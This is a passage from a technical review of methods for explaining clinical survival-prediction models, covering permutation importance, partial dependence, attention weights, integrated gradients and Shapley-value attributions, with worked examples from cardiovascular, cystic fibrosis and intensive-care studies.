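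Sood and Craven tested TIME on 100 simulated datasets, each with ten series, five of them relevant. TIME found 93% of the relevant series, and about 4% of those it selected were irrelevant. Shuffling single time steps found 84%, even though the researchers gave that method the number to pick. The simulated models suited TIME, though, because each relevant series had exactly one continuous window. If a real model uses only the first and last visits, TIME returns one window that also covers everything between them.

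### Cardiovascular events in young adults

Nguyen, Vasconcellos and colleagues (2023), in *Multivariate longitudinal data for survival analysis of cardiovascular event prediction*, applied TIME to CARDIA, an American cohort study whose participants were aged 18 to 30 when they enrolled in 1985–86. The analysis included 3,539 people who had attended all six examinations over 15 years, and used 35 variables, 32 of them measured repeatedly. The task was to predict a first cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, in the following 17 years, when 181 such events occurred.

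The team compared six ways of using the repeated measurements. A random survival forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, did best, with a C-index of 0.778. It used 249 summary statistics of the measurements, such as slopes and last values, plus age, sex and race. Dynamic-DeepHit reached 0.767, and a random survival forest given only the last examination reached 0.750. TIME takes so much computing that the team ran it only on the best model, with 100 shuffles. The published explanation therefore describes the forest, and Dynamic-DeepHit may have used the same data differently.

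Systolic blood pressure, glucose and waist girth ranked highest, with important windows that covered all six examinations. For smoking, LDL cholesterol and a parent's history of heart attack, early examinations mattered more than late ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that smoking and high LDL in early adulthood do lasting damage, whatever happens later. That is medically plausible, but their choice of inputs could also contribute to the LDL result. One of the forest's most influential inputs was the intercept of a straight line fitted to each person's LDL values, which is roughly the level at the first examination. Early values affect an intercept most, so swapping them would make this forest's predictions worse even if a model with different inputs could predict just as well from later values.

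Diastolic blood pressure shows how much a rank depends on the method. It ranked ninth by TIME, but Shapley attributions for the same forest placed its last value among the top predictors. Diastolic pressure was also among the top predictors in a second forest, which used groups of similar trajectories as inputs. Systolic and diastolic pressure rise and fall together, so a model can get much of the same information from either.

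Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they had few events, no second cohort to test the results on, and only Black and White participants from the United States. They also warn that none of their explanation methods implies causality. TIME needs series of equal length with measurements at matching times. The six scheduled examinations provided these, but ordinary health records don't, so an analyst has to put hospital records on a regular grid first. The filled-in values then contribute to the importance scores.

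### Correlated covariates and impossible patients

The cystic fibrosis table contains two pairs of near-duplicates. FEV1 and FEV1% both measure lung function, and weight largely determines BMI in adults. Changing one covariate in a pair while holding the other fixed probably understates their combined effect. If the effects are additive, lung function changes the predicted risk of respiratory death by 5.9 percentage points and nutritional status by 5.1, compared with 3.2 for days of antibiotics in hospital. The antibiotics rank second in the published table, just behind FEV1%, but would rank third if the pairs were combined. An analyst can test this by changing related covariates together, which TIME also allows.

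Changing one member of a pair also creates patients who can't exist. *ggRandomForests* (2016), a guide to software for survival forests, gives the example of a partial dependence calculation that varies BMI while height and weight stay fixed. A woman who weighs 58 kg would have to be 1.97 m tall to have a BMI of 15, and 1.29 m tall to have a BMI of 35. The training data contain no such combinations, so the network's predictions for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

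Langbein and colleagues use a simulation with 3,000 patients to show how misleading such a ranking can be. Two covariates were highly correlated and had equally strong but opposite effects on the hazard. The partial dependence curves of a random survival forest were nearly flat for both, so a reader would conclude that neither mattered much. The two covariates were nearly always high together or low together, so the forest had hardly any examples of one high and the other low, where their effects would have been clear.

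Accumulated local effects, a related method, recovered both effects. It sorts patients by their real value of the covariate, divides the range into narrow intervals, and moves each patient only from one edge of their own interval to the other. With $q_{k-1}$ and $q_k$ for the edges of interval $k$ and $n_k$ for the number of patients in it, the effect up to the upper edge of interval $K$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{interval }k}\Big[\hat f(q_k,x^i_{\setminus d})-\hat f(q_{k-1},x^i_{\setminus d})\Big].$$

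For a patient with a BMI of 21, the method might change the BMI from 20 to 22 but never to 35. The resulting curve combines these small steps across different patients, so when covariates are strongly correlated, it doesn't describe what would happen to any one patient across the whole range. The method also needs a single value to sort patients by, and a series of measurements has no obvious one.

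Correlated covariates can also distort permutation importance, in either direction. If a model uses two near-duplicates, it can still rely on one when the other is shuffled, so both look unimportant. But Sood and Craven note that shuffling can also inflate the scores of correlated covariates, because it creates unrealistic records on which the model performs badly. Conditional importance avoids such records by replacing each value with one that is likely given the patient's other covariates. It then measures only what a covariate adds to the rest, so two perfect duplicates each score zero, however heavily the model uses them.

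### Averages that cancel

Averaging over patients can hide a covariate even if nothing is correlated. In people with heart failure, low blood pressure is often a bad sign, while in others high blood pressure is the greater worry. Suppose a model has learned this from 100 patients:

| | Predicted risk at 100 mmHg | Predicted risk at 150 mmHg | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 patients with heart failure | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
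| 50 patients without | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Blood pressure moves every patient's predicted risk by 10 percentage points, but its partial dependence score is zero, so it would come last in a ranking like the one for cystic fibrosis.

Permutation importance does detect the effect of blood pressure. If half of each group has each blood pressure and the predicted risks are correct, the expected Brier score is 0.155. Shuffling blood pressure within the cohort gives half the patients the wrong value, and the score worsens to 0.160. This shows that blood pressure matters, but not that it works in opposite directions in the two groups. To see that, the analyst has to plot a curve for each patient, called an individual conditional expectation curve, next to the average, as Langbein and colleagues advise. Here half the curves would fall and half would rise. Shapley-based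 rankings can also avoid the cancellation, for example by averaging the absolute size of each patient's attributions, as Nguyen and Guilloux do.

### Rising and falling values

With longitudinal data, partial dependence can also miss a covariate because of how the analyst sets its values. Suppose a network adds $a$ times the latest creatinine value and $b$ times the rise since the previous visit to a patient's risk. If the analyst sets creatinine to $x$ at every visit, the rise is zero for every patient, so the average risk is $ax$ plus a constant and does not depend on $b$. Creatinine would therefore score exactly zero in a network that responded only to its rise ($a=0$), even if that rise drove every prediction. If the analyst changes only the latest value, the slope of the curve is $a+b$, so neither version separates the two coefficients.

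Swapping whole series between people, as TIME does, keeps each trend intact but replaces a person's level and trend together. Shuffling the values within a person's window comes closer to isolating the trend, because it changes only their order. In the CARDIA forest, order within the window mattered for most variables. However, shuffling turns a steady rise from 110 to 135 mmHg into a zigzag, which would change the predictions of a model that responds to variability as well as one that responds to the rise. The test also doesn't show whether rising values raise or lower the predicted risk.

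### What a ranking can still catch

A crude ranking is often good enough for checking a model before anyone uses it. Suppose that a hospital adds a code for cardiac arrest after a patient has died but dates it to the day of admission. A model trained on these records will look very accurate, and shuffling that one code will remove most of the accuracy. Developers who see an obscure code at the top of the list will know to check it. An effect with the wrong sign is useful in the same way. The apparent benefit of Gram-negative infection in the cystic fibrosis data is a reason to find out how the registry codes patients who never had the test. In the diabetes study, employment status, housing type and education were among the top predictors, and a hospital may want to discuss that before it lets the model influence care.

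A ranking can also help to shorten a list of inputs. Sood and Craven analysed a recurrent network that predicts death in hospital from 76 inputs over the first 48 hours of intensive care. They retrained it with only the 31 inputs that TIME had selected, restricted to their important windows. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a patient who dies a higher risk than one who survives, was 0.835, compared with 0.838 for the full network. But with 31 inputs and windows chosen at random, the AUROC still averaged 0.801. Because the inputs overlap so much, a low rank is weak evidence that a covariate is unnecessary, and it can't rule out that the model relies on a suspicious one. If the hospital's database held the cardiac arrest code twice under different names, shuffling either copy might reduce the model's performance very little.

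## Reading attention weights over past visits

A ranking of covariates usually doesn't show when a value mattered. Attention weights seem to show this, because a network such as Dynamic-DeepHit computes one for every earlier visit each time it makes a prediction, and an analyst can easily plot them. Whether a heavily weighted visit explains the patient's risk depends on how the network uses the weight, although a doctor who sees a tall bar in the plot will naturally look to that visit for the reason.

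### What one weight does

For a patient with $J$ visits, Dynamic-DeepHit averages the hidden states $h_j$ of all visits before the last into the context vector

$$c=\sum_{j=1}^{J-1}a_jh_j,$$

where the weights $a_j$ come from scoring each state against the last visit. A weight is the share of its state in $c$, and it has no other role in the prediction.

The last visit has no attention weight. The predicted risk may rise mainly because a patient's creatinine tripled at that visit, but a chart of the weights has no bar for it. The new value may instead change the bars for older visits, since it affects all of their attention scores.

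The weights must also sum to one. If a patient has only one earlier visit, that visit always has a weight of 1, even if the network makes no use of it. A weight of 0.3 is high for a patient with ten earlier visits, where an equal split would give 0.1 each, but low for a patient with two, where it would give 0.5 each.

In the cystic fibrosis data, the hidden state at visit 4 summarises all 90 covariates from visits 1 to 4. A large attention weight on visit 4 therefore doesn't mean that the network used the values from that visit, since the useful information may be a drop in body weight at visit 2. The attention weight also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the hidden state raises or lowers the predicted risk.

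Very different weights can also give the same prediction. Suppose that a patient has two earlier visits, that each hidden state has two entries, and that the rest of the network turns the context vector $(c_1,c_2)$ into a risk by applying the logistic function to the score $2c_1-c_2-2$. The table compares two sets of weights for a patient whose state barely changed between visits and for one whose state changed a lot:

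| Hidden states at visits 1 and 2 | Risk with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Risk with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.20) and (0.52, 0.23) | 23.2% | 23.3% |
| (0.10, 0.60) and (0.90, 0.10) | 10.1% | 37.5% |

For the first patient, one chart would show the highest weight on visit 1 and the other on visit 2, with almost no difference in the prediction. For the second patient, changing the weights would change the prediction a great deal. A reader who sees only the bars can't tell how much the weights affect a patient's prediction.

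### What the weights showed in cystic fibrosis

Lee and colleagues used the weights to study which patients' predictions depend on older data. They took the 3,710 patients with at least three visits and recorded which earlier visit had the largest weight. For 3,420 patients (92%), it was the second-to-last visit, the most recent one that could have a weight. They called these patients the short-term group and the other 290 the long-term group.

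If the largest weight fell on a random earlier visit, at most half the patients would be in the short-term group, so the preference for recent states is real. But the most recent state also summarises the most visits, so a network that relied heavily on a patient's first visit could still put most of its weight on that state.

The long-term group was healthier. Their best FEV1 averaged 3.37, compared with 2.36 in the short-term group. They also weighed more and had spent fewer days on intravenous antibiotics, and their predicted risk of respiratory death was 39% lower on average. Lee and colleagues find this pattern interesting, and it might mean that the network relies more on earlier visits when a patient is well. Alternatively, people in stable health may have nearly equal hidden states at every visit. Their scores would then be nearly equal too, and the largest weight could fall on almost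 any visit. The grouping uses only the position of the largest weight, so it treats a split of 0.51 and 0.49 the same as one of 0.99 and 0.01. Plotting how evenly the weights are spread in each group would help to decide between the two explanations.

### RETAIN and signed contributions

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) avoids two of these problems, the mixing of visits and the missing sign. A standard attention model runs a recurrent network over the visits and then averages its hidden states. RETAIN instead averages simple summaries, each computed from a single visit, and uses recurrent networks only to produce the weights.

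Let $x_{j,k}$ be 1 if medical code $k$ appears in the record of visit $j$, and 0 otherwise. Each code has its own vector $w_k$, and the summary of a visit is the sum of the vectors of its codes, $v_j=\sum_k x_{j,k}w_k$. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from the latest to the earliest. One produces a visit weight $\alpha_j$ through a softmax. The other produces a vector $\beta_j$, with entries between −1 and 1, that can shrink or reverse each entry of the visit summary. The context vector is

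$$c=\sum_j\alpha_j\,\beta_j\odot v_j,$$

and the model's score is $Wc+b$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters. In a yes-or-no prediction the logistic function turns this score into a probability. As everything after the weights is a sum, the score splits exactly into $b$ plus one contribution for each code at each visit:

$$\omega_{j,k}=\alpha_j\,W(\beta_j\odot w_k)\,x_{j,k}.$$

For example, suppose a code has the vector $(0.5,-1.0)$ and $W=(1.5,\,1.0)$. At a visit with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=(0.8,-0.2)$, the entry-by-entry product is $(0.4,\,0.2)$, and the contribution is $0.6\times(0.6+0.2)=0.48$, which multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 1.6. At another visit with $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=(-0.4,\,0.5)$, the same code contributes −0.32. The visit weights, 0.6 and 0.4, are fairly close and don't show that the code raises the score at one visit and lowers it at the other. Choi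 and colleagues write that $\alpha$ alone identifies the influential visit "but not why".

RETAIN predicted diagnoses of heart failure from the previous 18 months of records in a test with 3,884 patients who received the diagnosis and 28,903 who did not. Its AUROC was 0.871, the same as that of an ordinary recurrent network, which is harder to interpret. Logistic regression on counts of codes reached 0.790.

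Choi and colleagues give the example of a patient who had skin problems for some time, then an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. The model predicted a risk of 24.7%, to which the recent heart codes contributed a lot and the skin codes almost nothing. When they fed the visits to the model in reverse order, so that the heart disease came first, the predicted risk fell to 9.0%. The order of events therefore affected the prediction, but it took a second run of the model to find this out because no single bar in the first chart represents order.

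In a third run they added two medications for the irregular heartbeat, and the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. They take this to suggest that proper medication can help reduce the patient's risk of heart failure. The drop in predicted risk can't support that conclusion, because the model learned from records in which doctors chose who received these drugs, and the run only added codes to a record without changing anyone's treatment.

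The medication run also shows a limit of the contributions. Adding the two drugs reduced the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat because the recurrent networks recomputed $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the whole record. The formula for $\omega$ holds both fixed, so it gives a code's share of this particular score. Deleting the code could change the score by a different amount, or even in the other direction. For laboratory values, the contribution is also proportional to the number in the record. If the developer has standardised creatinine to an average of zero, an average creatinine always contributes zero, however much the model would respond to a higher one.

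### Codes and visits in a survival model

RETAIN predicts whether a diagnosis will follow. In *Contrastive Learning of Temporal Distinctiveness for Survival Analysis in Electronic Health Records* (2023), Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues read attention weights in a model that predicts when hospital patients will develop acute kidney injury. The model uses up to a year of earlier visits to predict survival without kidney injury for each of nine days. The data covered 56,779 patients, of whom 9,006 developed the condition. The model's time-dependent C-index was 0.699, compared with 0.693 for DeepHit.

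The model first uses attention to average the vectors of the codes within each visit. A transformer then relates the visits to one another, and a second attention step averages the results into one vector for the patient. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues chose a random patient who developed kidney injury on the second day in hospital and plotted the code and visit weights. The last of the five visits had the highest weight. Within that visit, the codes with the highest weights were for complications of chronic liver disease, a heart attack, and a group of bleeding disorders. The researchers cite medical literature that links all three to kidney injury.

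The explanation is therefore plausible, but that doesn't show that the model used those codes. Many serious diagnoses have some published link to kidney injury, so another selection from the same record might have looked just as convincing. The visit weights also apply to the transformer's output, where the vector for visit 5 may already contain information from the other four visits. The model also builds each code's vector partly from broader disease categories. For one rare lung diagnosis, the broadest category, all respiratory diseases, had the largest weight. A direct check would be to delete the heart attack code, run the model again, and see whether the survival curve changes.

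Taking out both attention-based averaging steps lowered the C-index from 0.699 to 0.680, so they evidently help the model predict. But a component can improve predictions without being interpretable. Developers still present attention weights as interpretable. *Bi-Axial Transformers* (2025), for example, plots the 20 highest weights for one randomly chosen patient whose death its model predicted correctly.

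### The dispute over attention as explanation

Most research on whether attention weights explain predictions concerns text, where the weights belong to words. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if weights faithfully describe what a model used, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Two of their tasks, recognising diabetes and telling acute from chronic anaemia, used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III.

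They ranked the words in each document by attention weight and by gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the input word changes. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For recurrent networks, $\tau$ averaged between 0.38 and 0.47 on the two medical tasks. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the average rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. Recurrent networks mix words in their hidden states, and this is therefore a likely cause of the poor agreement. Dynamic-DeepHit mixes visits in the same way.

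Next they changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. They shuffled the weights at random, and they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. Such weights were often easy to find. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but a set that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. The exception was patients whose notes indicated diabetes. A few words in those notes reveal the diagnosis, and moving the weight off them changed the prediction considerably.

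Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result and disputed the second. A trained network computes its attention weights from parameters that were trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace altered the weights by hand, one document at a time, so they did not show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers an explanation, not necessarily the only one.

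They therefore trained complete networks to imitate the original's predictions while producing weights as different as possible. This was harder than altering the weights for single documents, but it worked. On the diabetes task, one such network matched the original's F1 score of 0.775. (F1 combines the share of flagged patients who have the diagnosis with the share of diagnosed patients whom the model flags.) Its weights differed from the original's by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should concern anyone who wants one true account of a model from its attention weights.

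They also found that the original weights were far from arbitrary by testing them in a much simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from an imitator trained to differ from the original. The last comparison is a little unfair, because this was a more extreme imitator whose own F1 had dropped to 0.690. On film reviews, though, an imitator that matched the original's accuracy also produced poor weights. The simpler network scored 0.700 with them and 0.905 with the original weights.

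The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that a model can reach the same prediction with very different attention weights, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses a chart of those weights to explain why one patient's risk is high. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that weights can still carry information about which words tend to matter for a task. They distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, and argue that the earlier criticism does not undermine the plausible kind. This helps only a little in medicine, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation can persuade a doctor to trust a wrong prediction.

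In their simplest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter made all the attention weights equal and retrained the network. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, but it hardly changed on a task of sorting news articles. If a network predicts just as well with equal weights, there is little point in interpreting the learned ones. The test would be easy to apply to a survival model. For Dynamic-DeepHit, an analyst would set every attention weight to $1/(J-1)$, retrain, and compare the C-index with the original model's.

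Theory has not settled the matter, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that the formal arguments against attention are mistaken, but it defends "efficient attention", the part of the attention matrix that affects the output, rather than the raw weight.

### The same tests on clinical notes

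In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated the tests on tasks closer to survival prediction. They used notes from MIMIC-III to predict readmission, death within a year and 25 types of illness, and notes from 7,174 patients at a Boston hospital to predict complications after hip or knee surgery. Attention clearly improved the recurrent networks. For death within a year, it raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83, although logistic regression on word counts reached 0.82.

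The weights were no better as explanations than before. Their average agreement with gradients was between 0.24 and 0.49 for recurrent networks, and in most cases at least one very different set of weights gave the same prediction.

They also replaced the learned weights in a trained network with weights derived from the coefficients of the logistic regression. The AUROC dropped only from 0.83 to 0.80 for death within a year, and the largest drop, for types of illness, was from 0.86 to 0.81. For complications after knee surgery, it rose from 0.79 to 0.81. So these networks need some way to pick out relevant words, but several quite different ways work about equally well.

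It is unclear how strongly this applies to visits. The notes contained thousands of words on average, which allows many alternative sets of weights. A typical patient in the cystic fibrosis data has only about four weights, which are harder to rearrange without changing the prediction. But shuffling them could still have little effect, because yearly visits of a person with a slowly changing chronic disease may have very similar hidden states, and the last visit affects the prediction whatever the weights are. Finding out would require running the shuffling test on a trained survival model.

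### Attention weighted by gradients

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They compared six explanation methods on MIMIC-IV, a newer and larger version of the Boston hospital database. The three tasks were to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task they trained a recurrent network called StageNet, the same network with an added attention layer, and a transformer. They explained only about 1,000 randomly chosen samples because some methods were too slow for more.

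They judged each method by removing inputs and watching the predicted probability. Let $p(x)$ be the prediction for the full record and $R$ the set of inputs that a method rates as relevant. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those inputs are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when everything else is removed:

$$\text{comp}=p(x)-p(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{suff}=p(x)-p(x_R).$$

A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model predicts a 60% risk. If removing the inputs rated relevant lowers the prediction to 25%, comprehensiveness is 0.35. If keeping only those inputs gives 52%, sufficiency is 0.08. Fan and colleagues combine the two as $\text{comp}\times(1-\text{suff})$, which is 0.32 here. The result depends on the value the analyst substitutes for a removed one, since a network may respond to an odd replacement as well as to the loss of information.

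One of the leading methods was integrated gradients. It starts from a reference record $x^0$, the baseline, moves in a straight line to the patient's real record $x$, and adds up the gradient of the model's output $F$ along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x^0+s(x-x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,ds.$$

The attributions sum to $F(x)-F(x^0)$. To see why the whole path matters, suppose a model's predicted risk is 10% for any creatinine up to 1.0 mg/dL, climbs steadily to 30% at 2.0, and stays there. For a patient at 4.0, the ordinary gradient is zero because a slightly higher value changes nothing. Integrated gradients assigns creatinine the full 20 percentage points with a baseline of 1.0, but none with a baseline of 2.0. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, note that users often choose a baseline of zero. Zero is an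 impossible creatinine value in mg/dL but the average value if the developer has standardised the data, so an explanation should include the baseline and the scale.

The other leading method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and combines the results across the network. The gradient measures how strongly the output depends on the weight, which the weight alone doesn't show. In the second row of the invented example above, the score changes by −0.4 per unit of weight on visit 1 and by +1.7 per unit on visit 2. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the products are −0.36 and +0.17, so the second visit matters far more than its weight alone would suggest. The correction doesn't help in the first row, where the two gradients are nearly equal (0.80 and 0.81) and the products follow the weights.

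Gradient-weighted attention needs an attention layer, so Fan and colleagues could apply it to two of the three models, which gives six pairs of model and task. The other methods ran on all nine pairs. These were the head-to-head results:

| Compared with | Gradient-weighted attention was better in | Integrated gradients were better in |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4 of 6 | – |
| Gradient-weighted attention | – | 2 of 6 |
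| Kernel SHAP | 5 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| LIME | 5 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 5 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| GIM | 6 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| Random choice of inputs | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |

DeepLIFT and GIM also pass information backward through the network. LIME and Kernel SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, run the model on many altered copies of a record. DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than random highlighting in three of nine pairs, and GIM did worse in two, so using a published method does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

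Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which matters if a hospital wants to explain predictions for every patient. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 hours with LIME.

Gradient-weighted attention's lead over integrated gradients is small. If each of the six pairs were a coin toss, it would still win at least four about a third of the time. It did badly for the transformer on length of stay. Fan and colleagues attribute this to poor training, since that model's accuracy was 24%, compared with 59% for StageNet. They also recommend adding attention layers to recurrent models, saying that this did not harm prediction. That is true for most of their measures, but F1 for ketoacidosis fell from 0.168 to 0.057.

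Most importantly, the six methods did not include raw attention weights. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that a plot of $a_j$ over a patient's visits is faithful, despite the claim in its summary that attention is a faithful guide "when leveraged properly". Its tasks were also all classification tasks. To apply gradient-weighted attention or integrated gradients to a survival model, an analyst would first have to choose an output, such as the risk of death within five years. In Dynamic-DeepHit, gradient-weighted attention would still leave out the last visit, whose values never pass through the weights. Integrated gradients would include the last visit as well as the earlier ones, because they start from the inputs.

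### Weights and rates of change

The two patients discussed earlier both have a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL this morning, one up from 1.0 and the other down from 4.0. Dynamic-DeepHit could give both of them weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on their earlier tests while predicting very different risks. The difference would lie in the hidden states, which a chart of the weights doesn't show. RETAIN would give each past value a signed contribution, but it also has no term for the rise or fall. Suttaket, Vardhan and Kok (2024) make this objection to RETAIN and a similar model, AdaCare, in *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression*. Both models mark important variables at each time step but don't show how a value at one step connects with a value at the next. The paper also reports that the weights are often so spread out that a chart highlights many inputs at once.

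A developer can get round this by making the rate of change an input with its own weights. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, do so in a model that forecasts a patient's next measurements. For each variable it keeps the latest value, the time since that value, and the slope between the last two observations $o_a$ and $o_b$, taken at times $a$ and $b$:

$$\dot x=\frac{o_b-o_a}{b-a}.$$

CVTA applies one attention step to the latest values and another to the slopes. Each step produces a correction, and the forecast is the latest value plus both corrections. An analyst can therefore see how much the slopes contributed to a forecast, and the weights belong to named variables instead of mixed hidden states. The two creatinine patients would have slopes with opposite signs. But two noisy tests taken an hour apart can produce a very steep slope. CVTA also forecasts measurements, so a large weight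 on the creatinine slope shows that the model used it to predict the next laboratory result, not the risk of death.

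## Attributing a prediction to measurements at particular times

Computing Shapley values requires only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas reading attention weights, which are part of a network's internal states, takes some knowledge of the architecture. An analyst hides some of a patient's measurements, reruns the model, and works out from many such runs how much each measurement contributed to the prediction. In 2026 two research groups published versions of this method for dynamic survival models that can attribute part of a patient's predicted survival to a measurement such as a blood test from two years ago. Whether such an attribution describes the model depends heavily on what the analyst puts in place of the hidden values.

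### The Shapley value

Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide a payout among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the players are the model's inputs, and the payout is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Write $v(S)$ for the prediction when the model knows only the inputs in the set $S$. With $n$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

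$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the change in the prediction when the model receives input $i$ after the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all input orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$, so $\phi_i$ is the average change over all orders.

Suppose a model predicts the two-year risk of death for a patient with liver disease from bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, and albumin, a protein that a healthy liver makes. The predicted risk is 10% when the model is given neither value, 22% with only bilirubin, 16% with only albumin, and 40% with both. Adding bilirubin first raises the predicted risk by 12 points, and adding it second raises it by 24, so its Shapley value is the average, 18 points. For albumin the two changes are 6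 and 18, which average 12. The two Shapley values add up to 30 points, the difference between 10% and 40%, a property called local accuracy.

In the example, the two results add 12 and 6 points separately but 30 together. The Shapley value gives each result half of the extra 12 points, so a reader who sees only "18 and 12" can't tell that the model responds to the combination.

An exact calculation needs a prediction for every subset of inputs. Seven covariates in five yearly periods make 35 inputs and about 34 billion subsets, so software uses a sample of them. It either reveals the inputs in random orders or, as in Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to the predictions for random subsets.

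### Filling in the hidden values

A network can't run on half a record, so hiding a measurement means replacing it. With $x_S$ for the patient's known values and $X_C$ for the hidden ones, there are two common definitions of $v$:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_C)\big],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_C)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

Marginal replacement replaces the hidden values with values from other patients, without considering this patient's known values. Conditional replacement draws values that are likely given the known ones.

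The two can give very different attributions. Imagine a network that uses only this month's bilirubin and predicts a risk of 5% for each mg/dL. The average patient has 2 mg/dL, but our patient had 4 last month and has 4 this month. Bilirubin changes slowly in this cohort, so patients with 4 last month have 3.8 this month on average.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with neither value known | 10% | 10% |
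| With last month's value known | 10% | 19% |
| With this month's value known | 20% | 20% |
| With both known | 20% | 20% |
| **Attribution to last month's value** | 0 points | 4.5 points |
| **Attribution to this month's value** | 10 points | 5.5 points |

The marginal column correctly reflects the network's computation, because last month's value has no influence on the output. That value receives nearly half the credit in the conditional column because it helps predict this month's value.

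Marginal replacement also has a weakness when a network uses both months. It creates records with 4 mg/dL last month and 0.6 this month, a drop that hardly any real patient has. Partial dependence creates unrealistic records in the same way.

### Attribution curves for fixed covariates

Researchers first adapted these ideas to survival models in which each covariate has a single value. SurvLIME, which Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues describe in their review, doesn't use Shapley values. It generates random points near the patient's covariates, runs the model on each, and looks for a Cox model that gives similar predictions in that neighbourhood. With $H$ for the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up to time $t$), $x_k$ for the generated points and $w_k$ for weights that favour nearby points, it chooses the coefficients $b$ that minimise

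$$\sum_k w_k\sum_s v_{sk}^2\big[\ln H(t_s\mid x_k)-\ln H_0(t_s)-b^{\top}x_k\big]^2(t_{s+1}-t_s).$$

The factor $v_{sk}$ corrects for comparing logarithms instead of the hazards themselves. Each covariate gets one coefficient for all times, so SurvLIME can't show that surgery raises the risk at first and lowers it later. Another objection in the review is that SurvLIME's developers simulated their test data from a Cox model, where a Cox approximation is most likely to work.

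*SurvSHAP(t)* calculates separate Shapley values for predicted survival at each horizon, so each covariate has a curve over time. At each horizon, the curves add up to the difference between the patient's predicted survival and the average prediction. An analyst can rank covariates by the area between each curve and zero, $\int|\phi_t|\,dt$. On two simulated datasets with Cox models, these rankings had correlations of 0.917 and 0.745 with the known true rankings, compared with 0.763 and 0.454 for SurvLIME.

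Its developers also simulated 1,000 patients with one covariate whose effect reverses over time. They counted the patients for whom a covariate's curve spent at least 5% of the period on each side of zero. The reversing covariate's curve did so in 95.4% of patients with a random survival forest, and in none with a Cox model, which can't represent a reversal. But with the forest, the curve for a covariate that was almost pure noise also did so in 48.1% of patients, presumably because a curve that stays near zero crosses it easily. A change of sign therefore means little unless the curve moves well away from zero on both sides.

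For neural networks there is a faster way to estimate such curves. Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025), in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, average integrated gradients over many baseline patients $\tilde x$ drawn from the data. Their method, GradSHAP(t), gives covariate $j$ the attribution

$$\phi_j^t=\mathbb E_{\tilde x,\,s}\Big[(x_j-\tilde x_j)\,\frac{\partial f\big(t\mid \tilde x+s(x-\tilde x)\big)}{\partial x_j}\Big],\qquad s\sim U(0,1).$$

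In their tests, it ranked covariates almost exactly as SurvSHAP(t) did and ran much faster, especially with many covariates. It uses real patients as baselines, so nobody has to decide what a "zero" laboratory value should mean.

The $t$ in both names is the prediction horizon. A longitudinal record also has measurement dates, which these methods do not account for. A curve can show that bilirubin matters more for survival at five years than at one, but not whether the influential result came from last week or from three years ago. Langbein, Koenen and Wright note that covariates that change over time need specialised networks and explanation methods.

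### From single values to series

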